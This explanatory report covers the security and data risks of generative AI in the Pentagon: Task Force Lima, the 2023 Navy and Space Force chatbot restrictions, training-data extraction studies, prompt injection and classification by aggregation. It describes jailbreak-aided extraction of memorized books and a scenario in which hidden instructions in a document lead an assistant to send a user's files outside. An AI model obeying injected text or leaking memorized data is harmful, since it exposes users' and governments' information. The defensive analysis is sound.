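# Capt. M. Xavier Lugo on the Security and Data Risks of Generative AI in the Pentagon

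## Who is Capt. Lugo, and why did the Navy and Space Force restrict chatbots in 2023?

Capt. M. Xavier Lugo is a US Navy officer who commanded Task Force Lima, the Pentagon group that studied how the US military should use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code or images on request. The task force ran from August 2023 to December 2024. When it began, OpenAI's public chatbot, ChatGPT, was less than a year old, and any service member with a web browser could paste an official document into it. Part of Lugo's job was to identify the risks of doing so.

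In September 2023 the Navy advised its personnel against using commercial chatbots for operational work, and the Space Force told its workforce to stop using web-based ones without approval. In October the Pentagon issued department-wide guidance that discouraged outright bans. Lugo saw no conflict between the services' restrictions and the Pentagon's guidance, although they appear inconsistent.

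### A supply officer in charge of AI

Lugo came to the subject from logistics. According to DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision*, an interview from late September 2023, Lugo had served 28 years in the Navy and had long experience in the Supply Corps, which handles the fleet's stores and purchasing. Lugo has a degree in mechanical engineering, has written code since high school, and studied operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources) at the Naval Postgraduate School. Before Task Force Lima, Lugo was assigned to modernize logistics software for the entire Navy. That background was in putting systems into service, and Lugo described the new job in similar terms. "We're not here to build models," Lugo said of the parent office, explaining that its task was to make them work in military settings.

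Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up the task force inside the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) with a memo of 10 August 2023, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023). Hicks told the group to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department, which meant speeding up promising projects and finding ways to protect against the risks. CDAO (2023) named Lugo as mission commander in an announcement the same day. In it, Lugo said that the services and combatant commands already wanted the technology for intelligence and operational planning as well as office work.

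Hicks asked the group for recommendations that other bodies would then take up. It had no authority to publish official guidance of its own, as DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* explained that November. Lugo described three phases: learning what the department wanted, working alongside projects already under way, and handing the results to the CDAO Council, a senior committee that could turn them into policy. Lugo had a core team of about 15 and close to 500 contacts around the department, some of them, in Lugo's phrase, "watching from the bleachers."

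The first phase produced about 180 proposed uses. Lugo emphasized low-risk ones, such as a tool that would answer questions about personnel rules by searching the military's many policies and publications. At about the same time, Hicks told reporters that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI.

Lugo's task force had up to 18 months, until February 2025, a limit Lugo attributed to the "immediate nature of the technology." The CDAO closed it on 11 December 2024, a few months early according to Breaking Defense (2024), and gave its findings to a new unit with $100 million to spend on deploying generative AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reported that Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, said some of the task force's leaders would join that unit and others would move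 to different projects, but it did not say which Lugo would do. By then, Lugo was no longer appearing in the outlet's coverage as an interviewee. DefenseScoop noted in October 2024 that Pentagon spokespeople had not met its requests for an interview since August. Lugo's two long interviews with the outlet took place in autumn 2023, when the task force was still in its learning phase, so they are best read as early judgments.

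### What counts as sensitive

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes text, code or summaries on request. Training produces a numerical record of which words and ideas tend to go together, and the program uses that record to calculate a probable response. The request, called a prompt, includes everything the user supplies, such as a question, an instruction or a 40-page document to summarize. A commercial chatbot sends the prompt to the company's computers, so a military user has disclosed the text to an outsider before the model responds.

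Whether that matters depends on the kind of text. Classified information is material that officials have formally judged would damage national security if released. Only people with clearances may see it, on networks built for it. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not classified, but law or policy protects it from release. *Navigating Large Language Models, Client Confidentiality, and Controlled Unclassified Information*, an article for Air Force lawyers by Lt. Col. Jeremy DeLaCerda, lists the kinds of CUI that a military legal office handles every day, including law enforcement reports and personnel, financial and health records. A large amount of other material is neither classified nor CUI, but only some of it has been approved for public release.

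As DeLaCerda points out, a Pentagon instruction has required personnel since March 2020 to do business involving CUI only on the department's own systems or on approved contractor systems. A sailor who pasted a personnel file into ChatGPT in early 2023 was therefore already breaking a rule. The 2023 documents added to that rule.

### The Navy memo

Jane Rathbun, the Navy's acting chief information officer, issued the first of these restrictions on 6 September 2023. It covered the whole Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps. Rathbun wrote that commercial models "are not recommended for operational use cases" until the department had investigated and approved security controls for them. Federal News Network's report on the memo gave ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA as examples.

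Rathbun's reason was that these models save every prompt, which raised a worry about operational security (OPSEC), the practice of keeping an adversary from learning plans and movements from small, often unclassified details. A supply clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up a delivery schedule may reveal nothing secret, but the schedule is then stored on a company's servers. The memo went further than the CUI rule because it discouraged operational use even when the prompt contained nothing that the law protected.

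Rathbun did not rule out using LLMs outside operations, but users had to proofread and fact-check inputs and outputs, and test any AI-written code away from live systems before relying on it. Rathbun held each organization's leaders responsible for security holes and violations their people created. The Navy also planned to offer LLMs through Jupiter, its own data platform.

The memo's wording was "not recommended," but officials later read it as a prohibition. In January 2025 the Navy emailed sailors to tell them to avoid DeepSeek, a new Chinese chatbot. Cmdr. Tim Hawkins, a Navy spokesman, told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the email was a reminder of the 2023 memo, which he said prohibited sailors from using any "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems." DeLaCerda also calls it a "no operational use" rule. The memo's legal standing is less clear than either reading suggests.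 The Marine Corps (2024) marked it as "superseded" in the reference list of its 4 December 2024 guidance, weeks before Hawkins described it as standing guidance. The Marine Corps' *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* (2026) then cited the memo again among its references.

### The Space Force pause

Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, went further in a 29 September memo to all Guardians, as the service calls its members. The memo barred them from using web-based generative AI without formal approval from Costa's office.

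The memo's exact scope is unclear because reporters described it differently. *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, said the ban applied to government computers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* emphasized government data, which Guardians could not enter into such tools without approval. Federal News Network described the widest ban, which covered all use of generative AI for work, even with public information. Under that account, a Guardian could not have asked ChatGPT to shorten a published press release. The memo could have contained all three provisions.

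Costa gave the reason as "data aggregation risks" and did not elaborate. In security work, aggregation usually refers to the danger that separate harmless facts will reveal something sensitive when combined. Costa also raised cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules, according to a Bloomberg story that Stars and Stripes carried. Seth Whitworth, a Space Force official responsible for cyber and data, explained the decision more frankly at a conference in February 2025. "There was fear that data would leak," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, and there was "a whole lot of unknowns." It sounds as though the Space Force was reacting more to the discovery that its people were using untested tools than to a known leak.

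The Space Force described the measure as temporary from the start. Maj. Tanya Downsworth, a spokesperson, called it a "strategic pause" and said that fuller guidance might follow within 30 days. Costa predicted in the same memo that generative AI would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce," and Costa's office was taking part in Task Force Lima. In June 2024, Guardians got an approved chatbot to experiment with, the Air Force's NIPRGPT.

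### The Pentagon's interim guidance

The department-wide rules came last. The Marine Corps notice *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* (2024) dates them to 15 October 2023. Lugo's team drafted them and the CDAO's leadership approved them, but the Pentagon kept the text internal. The public knows about the rules from a summary that a CDAO spokesperson emailed to a reporter for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* in November.

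According to that summary, the Pentagon did not want its components to enforce "outright bans." It asked them to document the risks of each proposed use, decide and justify which ones they could accept, and plan how to reduce the rest. Personnel remained accountable for any decision they made using a model, and the department encouraged them to label documents written with AI assistance.

The Pentagon left the tools available, but its guidance was much firmer about what people could type. Nobody was to enter classified information or CUI into a publicly available tool. Everything used as input also "must be approved for public release." A routine email between two offices might be neither classified nor CUI, but it still could not go into ChatGPT if nobody had cleared it for publication.

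Lugo said in September that the task force had collected the guidance the services and other federal agencies had already written, added what it had learned, and would use the result to show everyone their "left and right limits." The task force therefore drew on the stricter service rules, which suggests that headquarters was not correcting the Navy and Space Force for being too cautious.

### Where Lugo stood

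Lugo had known about the Space Force memo in advance and said in the November interview with DefenseScoop that he had had no reason to seek changes to it. He said the interim guidance set a minimum that each service was free to add to, and that the Space Force had "the right to pursue guidance that is even more restrictive." It would also have been hard for him to say anything else, because the task force could not issue policy or overrule a service, and it depended on the services for nearly everything it learned.

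Lugo was more relaxed about public chatbots than Costa. The task force still saw a use for them in "the first drafts of documents" and other non-operational work, which is close to the limit Rathbun had set for the Navy. Some units were also experimenting with public models in order to understand them. For both reasons, Lugo thought the Pentagon needed to remind people of the OPSEC and CUI rules that already applied to them, but did not need to restrict access. Lugo conceded that nobody yet knew how easily a stranger could extract what other users had typed by questioning a model.

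Lugo's position did differ from the Space Force's, despite what he said about shared viewpoints. Under the broadest account of Costa's memo, a Guardian who used ChatGPT to draft a public notice would have broken the rule while doing something Lugo thought the tool was good for. Lugo reconciled the two positions by separating the branch's job from the task force's: a single branch might sensibly ban some uses for a while, and the task force could continue testing public models cautiously. This works as long as the ban is short, because a workforce under a long ban can't learn the technology's limits by using it. In Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024), Lugo said that February that using the technology was "the only way that we're going to learn the limits."

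### Chaillan's objection

Nicolas Chaillan, who had been the first chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, thought the pause would make the security problem worse. He had resigned in 2021, complaining that the Pentagon adopted technology too slowly. Chaillan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people who had come to rely on chatbots would turn to their own phones and private accounts if they couldn't use them on government equipment. He expected this to increase "shadow IT," technology that staff use for work without their employer's approval, and to leave the security office knowing less than before about what information was getting out. In a September email to Costa and other senior officials, Chaillan added that the decision would put the United States "years behind China."

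Chaillan also had a financial stake as the founder of Ask Sage, a platform that gives government users access to several companies' models. The pause cut off some of its customers, at least 500 people by Chaillan's count. Chaillan said that about 500 Guardians had used the platform over six months with no reported security incident, and claimed more than 10,000 users elsewhere in the Defense Department, some of whom paid the $30 monthly fee themselves. A Pentagon spokesperson could not verify the number of users. BigBear.ai, a defense technology company, agreed in November 2025 to buy Ask Sage for about $250 million and make Chaillan its chief technology officer, according to CyberScoop's *BigBear.ai to buy Ask Sage, strengthening security-centric AI for federal agencies*. The law firm Goodwin (2026), which advised Ask Sage, has since announced that the sale is complete.

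None of this makes the argument wrong, but it does affect how well the figure of 500 supports it. The figure counts customers who lost a service, and Chaillan didn't say how many of them then turned to a private phone. He said Ask Sage already met the security requirements, but its status was less settled than that implied. In July 2023 a Pentagon spokesman, Tim Gorman, had told Bloomberg that the military services could temporarily authorize it for unclassified information that was releasable to the public. The company was still seeking permission to handle controlled information. Chaillan's stronger complaint was that Costa had treated a platform built on government clouds in the same way as a public website.

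Official opinion on bans in general moved toward Chaillan's. The interim guidance, issued about two weeks after Costa's memo, opposed them, and the Marine Corps guidance of December 2024 states that commands "are discouraged from banning" generative AI. The Marines' reason was that commanders should balance the tools' benefits against the risks, and they did not cite the use of personal phones.

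## How can information given to a chatbot reach someone else?

The restrictions of 2023 assumed that text typed into a chatbot could reach other people, and Lugo suggested one way this might happen. In remarks DefenseScoop published on 9 November 2023, Lugo said the world was still learning how vulnerable models were to reverse engineering and how they "can be interrogated to acquire information." Lugo thought the information could come from a model's "foundational data," the text a company had trained it on, or from "actual other prompts that have been fed into that."

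Researchers have shown repeatedly that outsiders can get a model to reproduce some of its training text. This method could expose another user's prompt only if the company had trained the model on it, and the main extraction studies recovered books and web pages rather than prompts. A prompt is more likely to leak from the company's stored copy, which an outsider can reach without using the model.

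### The path of a prompt

Suppose a supply officer pastes a list of 60 spare parts into a public chatbot and asks for a tidier version. The list gives part numbers, quantities and delivery dates, and none of it is classified.

The list is certain to leave the government network as soon as the officer presses enter, because the model runs on the company's computers. The officer can delete the conversation afterwards but cannot check what happens to the company's copy.

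It is almost as certain that the company will store the list, at least for a while. David C and Paul J, two technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in the centre's *ChatGPT and large language models* in March 2023 that the provider could see every query, stored it, and would "almost certainly" use it at some point to develop the service or the model. They advised people not to type anything into a public chatbot that would cause trouble if it became public. Lugo's team wrote a similar rule seven months later.

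Once the company has stored the list, other people might see it. The company's employees and contractors may be able to read it, depending on the terms the officer accepted. A court can order the company to keep or hand over its records. In May 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Intruders can steal the records. The company can also expose them by accident or sell itself to an owner that is less strict about privacy.

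Chatbot companies have already exposed users' information by accident. A breach at OpenAI in March 2023 made the information of hundreds of customers visible to others, according to the University of Manchester's *The risks, threats and solutions*. In January 2025, researchers found a security gap at DeepSeek that had exposed more than a million records to the public. DeLaCerda notes that the records included what users had typed. Such exposures rarely affect any one user, but an adversary who finds one can read the prompts directly.

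The company may also train a later model on the list. Whether it does depends almost entirely on its terms, which differ between companies and change over time. In March 2025, according to DeLaCerda, OpenAI trained on users' prompts unless they opted out, while Anthropic did so only if they opted in. Under those terms, OpenAI could train on the prompts of an officer who had never looked at the settings, but Anthropic could not.

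A stranger could question the new model and get the list back, as Lugo feared, only after that training. DeLaCerda calls this "theoretically possible." It is probably rare, because models retain only a small part of their training text closely enough to repeat it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and notes that a model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times. The officer's list might appear once among trillions of words, so the model would be unlikely to memorize it. It still could, since *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that early attacks recovered some rare and sensitive passages as well as common ones.

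The Navy's memo conflated several of these steps when it warned, as Federal News Network reported, that LLMs save every prompt. The company running the chatbot, rather than the model, saved the prompts in its own records. David C and Paul J had explained six months earlier that a model's contents stayed fixed after training, and that a query did not add anything for other users to find.

The memo's advice was still sound, because a parts list on a company's server is exposed whether or not a model has learned it. But the distinction affects how a security office should respond. The office can negotiate how long a company keeps its records and who may open them, and ask the company to delete a particular file, but it has far fewer options once the company has trained a model on the text.

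### What researchers have extracted from models

A model learns to predict some passages in its training text so exactly that it can continue them word for word. Researchers call this memorization. Training-data extraction means getting the model to output such a passage.

In an early study in 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered only about 600 passages from GPT-2, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, and had to check by hand whether each one existed on the internet. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the checking in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They assembled nine terabytes of public web text and counted a success only when a model reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row from it. A token is a word or part of a word, so 50 tokens make about 37 English words. To choose that length, the researchers looked at news articles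 written after the training data had been collected. They found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled the figure to be safe.

Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in fees. They estimated that paying for more queries could yield over ten times as many. Before their attack, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. OpenAI had trained it to behave like an assistant, which made it much less likely to output its training text but did not remove the text from the model. As far as the researchers could tell, the weakness they exploited was specific to ChatGPT.

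They had told OpenAI about it on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days to publish, so the paper appeared about three weeks after Lugo's remark. Lugo was right that the public did not yet know how vulnerable the models were, although OpenAI already knew in part.

More recent work has recovered much longer passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and compared the result with the original. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A "jailbreak" is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The cost covers the main stage of each run.

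| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Jailbreak needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No | $2 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes | $1 |

The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model. They are also the best results for one extremely famous book. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, and most runs on those still in copyright recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the companies had finished collecting their training data, and recovered nothing. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text, though, as the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. Companies have since replaced all four models, but when the researchers tried again in December 2025, their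 method still worked on some of the systems.

A foreign intelligence service looking for the officer's parts list would have a harder job than Ahmed and colleagues, who knew which text they wanted, had its first lines, and could compare the output with a copy. They were also looking for books that circulate widely in the collections companies use for training. The biggest obstacle for the service may be having no copy to check against. When the researchers tried *A Game of Thrones* on GPT-4.1, they recovered none of it by their measure, but the model wrote new passages with similar events and the same characters. Someone who asked a model for a Navy parts list could likewise get a convincing invention and be unable to tell that it was false.

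Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as extraction. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model whose training text is public. They compared Wikipedia passages the model had seen in training with similar passages written later, which it could not have memorized. When they asked for ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of those it had not. Roughly a quarter of the apparent successes on short passages were therefore good guesses.

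The same team found passages that a model had memorized but that nobody could extract in practice, because the model was so unlikely to produce them that no realistic number of attempts would be enough. A trace of the officer's list could remain in a model this way and still be useless to an adversary.

The threshold for counting a match affects how much memorization a study reports. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputed a claim that specially retrained models could reproduce 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books. The paper behind that claim counted matches of only five words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries that might have given away the wording. Cooper accepted that the longest recovered passages, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine. Cooper, who also worked on the 2023 ChatGPT study and the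 book study, agrees that models leak training text but disputes the amount.

The first half of Lugo's remark has therefore held up well, but the second half, about other users' prompts, remains unproven. The ChatGPT study could not have settled it, because Nasr and colleagues counted only text they could match to public web data, which would not have included private prompts. Still, in *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, a 2025 survey from the Air Force Institute of Technology, Yorkman and Reith found no design that provably prevents a model from memorizing and leaking private information. The surest protection is to keep sensitive text out of the training data.

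### Prompt injection

Lugo was describing a person who questions a model to find out what it has learned. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker who may never use the chatbot hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a supplier's PDF, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

A contractor's document might contain hidden instructions to copy the supply officer's other files to an outside address, which an AI assistant could follow when the officer asks it to summarize the document. This could happen even if the company had never trained on those files. The danger depends on what the assistant can open and where it can send things, so it grows when an organization connects it to mailboxes and shared drives. Whether a closed network stops such attacks is a separate question that bears on the alternative Lugo preferred.

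The NCSC uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input that a user designs to make a model behave in an unintended way, including revealing confidential information. That definition would include some of what Lugo called interrogation. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it identifies a risk that Lugo's published remarks did not cover. *Prompt Injections* (2026), a Center for Internet Security warning to American state and local governments, cites public reports that attackers are already testing the technique to steal sensitive information.

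### Samsung and the US cyber agency

The best-known leaks have been much simpler and began when employees pasted or uploaded material they shouldn't have. In spring 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company responded that May by banning generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks.

Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded "sensitive contracting documents" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend federal networks against hackers. Sen. Charles Grassley (2026) quoted the report in a letter asking Gottumukkala whether it was accurate. The documents were not classified, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security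 clearances. They were the kind of material that officials used to mark "for official use only" and now treat as CUI, so a Pentagon employee who did the same would have broken the 2023 input rules.

CISA's information office had given Gottumukkala a temporary exception to use ChatGPT, which DHS blocked for most of its employees, according to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. DHS was tightening its rules at about the same time. In June 2025, Murray (2025) reported in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* that a new DHS policy had ended Coast Guard members' use of commercial chatbots for work and directed them to three federal tools.

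The uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a DHS-level review of whether they had exposed government information. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* attributes this to four DHS officials. The agency learned of the data spill from the alerts but could not use them to recover the documents. On 5 February, Grassley was still asking for the review's findings, and he also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

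Outside experts disagreed about how far the information might have spread. Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general who runs the company Forward Edge-AI, told ClearanceJobs that information placed in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all." His claim repeats the Navy memo's mistake in a stronger form, since an upload reaches the company and not every other user. Ensar Seker, the security chief at the threat intelligence firm SOCRadar, said more cautiously that the agency could no longer fully verify whether anyone had kept, reused or exposed the documents. It is hard to say much more without access to OpenAI's records.

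The case gives some support to both sides of the argument over bans. The documents got out through an official exception to a block, which suggests a stricter block would have stopped this upload. But the agency found out because its security controls flagged the files, and it would probably have learned nothing if an employee had sent them from a private phone, which was Chaillan's objection to the Space Force pause.

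DHS moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters at the end of February, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) listed the uploads among several recent unflattering stories about Gottumukkala, but did not give them as the reason for the move.

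## How can unclassified facts add up to a secret?

Gottumukkala uploaded files that the government already treated as sensitive. But a model can also reveal classified information by combining unclassified facts, even if no one gives it a sensitive file. This is called classification by aggregation, and it is probably the risk Costa had in mind in the Space Force memo. Lugo discussed it in more detail at a CDAO symposium on defense data in February 2024.

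An audience member asked how the task force was handling the risk that LLMs might combine unclassified data and accidentally reveal classified information. Lugo laughed because people had already asked him about it some five times that day, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*. He answered, "I can't officially say if it's a problem yet," but said he could "theorize pretty confidently" that unclassified data can combine to show something classified. He was confident because aggregation was already a problem before generative AI. He thought the speed of LLMs and the amount of information they can reach made it worse. But he also doubted that anyone could trust a secret from a model, because the information behind it would be so varied that he didn't know whether it would be classified, or even "real or not."

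Lugo told the outlet afterwards that his concern was narrower: information that is already public, such as OPSEC details that together show where a unit will be and when. The challenge, he said, "really is not that data is accessible from our systems." He also mentioned maintenance manuals and other publications that seem unclassified individually. If he was right, the 2023 rules on prompts could do little about this risk, since an adversary can run a model on public documents without anyone at the Pentagon using a chatbot.

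### Twenty ships and ten weeks

In an invented example, an adversary knows that one of 20 ships will leave on a mission within the next ten weeks, but not which ship or which week. That makes 200 possible combinations of ship and week. The adversary then finds three facts in three unrelated public sources.

| Public fact | Combinations left by this fact alone | Combinations left after adding it to the facts above |
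|---|---|---|
| Repair contracts keep 16 ships in the yard for all ten weeks | 40 | 40 |
| Dredging closes the harbor channel in every week except 3 and 7 | 40 | 8 |
| A training calendar gives each ship three weeks of inspections in port | 140 | 1 |

The repair contracts and the dredging notice leave four ships that could sail in week 3 or week 7. The calendar shows that three of them have inspections in both weeks. The fourth has an inspection in week 3 but is free in week 7, so it must be leaving in week 7, even though nobody published its sailing date.

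The training calendar settles the question, but on its own it is the least informative of the three, so an officer deciding whether to release it would see little reason to withhold it.

A single change can also make the answer uncertain. If a shipyard finishes early and releases a fifth ship with no inspections in weeks 3 or 7, there are three possible answers. Anyone relying on the old contract notice would still find only one and have no reason to doubt it.

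### What a model changes

A person could piece together a secret from unclassified facts without AI, and the Navy worried about this long before ChatGPT. FAS reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had told classifiers to pay more attention to compilations of unclassified information, before the current executive order on classification took effect in 2009. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) described a hypothetical case in which a user asks for NASA's biggest security vulnerability and a model gives a true, classified answer inferred from a mass of documents. The paper called for more analysis of how likely this was, and Lugo's position in 2024 was roughly the same.

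AI mainly reduces the human labor involved. Someone looking for the sailing date has to realize that dredging notices matter and then find them. AI agents, which are models that can search and use other tools over many steps, can do much of this work. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name hidden, calls it a first paper, and mentions in another post the good food near campus. The platform displays the city. An agent can compare these details with the conference's public list of papers, which shows authors and their institutions, and begin to identify the researcher. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes 1,000 test cases of this type, in which no single search result contains the sensitive conclusion. These studies support Lugo's point about speed and reach, but they are about private individuals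 and ordinary data, and military secrets may be harder to infer.

Some evidence also supports Lugo's doubt about whether the secret is real. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, invented 16 companies, wrote public records for them, and had six systems, four of them LLMs, answer 128 questions about the companies' private affairs. On 56 of the questions, no system was ever right. Each system could have gotten most of its score by always guessing the most common answer. When the LLMs supported an answer with a quotation from the records, they were right in only 49% to 73% of the cases that could be scored. Al Ameen, an independent researcher, was comparing them with his own tool, which he had developed on the same companies, so the comparison may favor the tool. Still, a quotation from a real document is weak evidence that a model has found a real secret.

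Even a tip that is right half the time is useful to an adversary, who can watch the pier in week 7 to see whether it is correct. Checking is more awkward for the Pentagon, because a security officer who sees the same tip in a chatbot's answer needs access to the real schedule to know whether anything has leaked. If the officer rushes to suppress the tip, that may confirm that it is true.

### A rule written for documents

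American classification rules already cover combinations of unclassified facts, under the name "classification by compilation." The Pentagon's current manual, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), uses the term for cases where unclassified items together reveal an association or relationship that meets the ordinary standard for classification and that none of them reveals alone.

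Only an original classification authority, a senior official with written authority to classify information first, can make that decision. The official must be able to describe the damage disclosure would do to national security. The decision then goes into a classification guide, where other staff can look up what is classified, at what level and for how long. Under the manual, officials should not classify a collection merely because it is large. In the invented example, an official could classify the link between the fourth ship and week 7, and staff would then mark any document that put the three facts together.

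Specialists have argued about this rule for decades. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a book chapter based on a 1992 article, begins with the objection that classifying a compilation of unclassified items might seem obviously wrong. One alternative is to classify whichever piece reveals the secret. That would mean withholding the training calendar, but the calendar reveals nothing secret until someone else publishes a dredging notice.

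The rule works fairly well for a report that one person writes and another can review before it goes out. It fits a model's answers badly, partly because an official has to foresee a dangerous combination to put it in a guide, and 1,000 unclassified facts can form more than 166 million different groups of three. A model makes a new combination whenever someone asks a new question. According to an undated post on a Canisius University blog, a model may also infer something no human knew before, which no official could have considered.

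The official's authority to classify is also limited to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The government can withhold the Navy's calendar, but not a city's dredging notice or an answer that a foreign analyst gets from a foreign model.

Aggregation can also happen inside the government's own systems, a case Lugo was not describing. Ahmadi, Green and colleagues, of the defense contractor Intuitive Research and Technology, warn that an LLM gathers data into the model itself or into the archive it draws on, which makes it hard to keep the system at its intended classification level. An office could load only unclassified files and still end up with a tool that gives classified answers.

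Publishing less is the obvious defense, but it strains the secrecy system and reduces transparency. An essay in Lawfare recalls that a Defense Department commission called the system already "overloaded" in 1956, and argues for balancing security with transparency even though adversaries now use LLMs to penetrate American secrets. Al Ameen instead tested replacing precise statements with vaguer ones that were still true. This hid from four LLMs every fact that depended on a single passage, and needed 40% less editing than deletion. The Navy could similarly announce inspections "this spring," but the ship's sailing date depends on three sources, and the Navy controls only some of them.

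### The guide that Lugo promised

To address this problem, Lugo's team was already writing a classification guide for LLMs. "I have to have that done in order to claim 'mission complete,'" he told DefenseScoop. He revealed little about its contents. The task force was also helping a group from several agencies write guidelines for the rest of the government, since aggregation, he said, was "not a DOD-unique problem."

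The task force closed ten months later. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* mentions no finished guide and recommends further research on "classification by aggregation." No published guide from Lugo or the interagency group can be found.

Someone may still have finished the guide. The DoD manual bars the public release of even unclassified guides, because their entries could reveal something sensitive when read together. A closed unit's guides pass to its parent organization, so the CDAO may have one that outsiders have never seen. But the request for more research suggests that the task force had not solved the central problem, even if it finished the guide.

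The nearest public equivalent is a March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the government. The notice prohibited agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into any AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control (ISOO, 2026). It did not mention what a model might assemble from unclassified material. As of early December 2026, ISOO's list of notices includes no other notice on AI, and its notice on compilation dates from 2017.

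The same document describes a type of AI system that takes in outside information but does not pass on what its users type. Such a system would protect a planner's prompts, but it could also combine information from the public web with whatever the planner had uploaded.

The Pentagon has begun to use AI in classification. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, the tools will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). A complete digital record might one day help officials check combinations of facts for secrets, but Feinberg's stated reasons were to correct wrong classifications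 and release information sooner. Lawrence notes that an adversary can infer sensitive information from declassified fragments, so faster release could make aggregation easier.

### Bomb-disposal manuals

Lugo had named maintenance manuals as a source of accidental secrets, and in 2026 the military warned about bomb disposal manuals. Its main technical center for explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) told technicians not to upload restricted technical material to generative AI systems, even ones the Pentagon had approved. DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* reported that the warning concerned an online library that technicians from all the services use to identify American and foreign weapons and make them safe.

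Internal correspondence suggested that users "may be attempting" to upload material from the library. Josh Phillips, a Navy spokesperson, said there were no known incidents. He described the dangers as leaks to adversaries and the spread of instructions that could help someone build or use explosive weapons.

The library differs from the case Lugo described because it holds CUI and classified material and was never public, but aggregation still matters. Brian Castner, a former EOD officer, told DefenseScoop that other countries would want to know which of their weapons American technicians can and can't take apart. A single manual shows this for one weapon, but only the whole collection shows which weapons have no manual, so uploading the library creates a very different risk from uploading one file. Phillips said the EOD community was still looking for ways to use generative AI with its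 technical data.

### What prompts could reveal about planners

Prompts can add up as well. In *An Emerging Risk*, Lt. Col. Clay Johnson argues that officers' prompts together form a "cognitive fingerprint" of how American planners think. Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the National Defense University, wrote the article after the Pentagon launched its own chatbot site, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. It is an opinion article rather than research or official policy.

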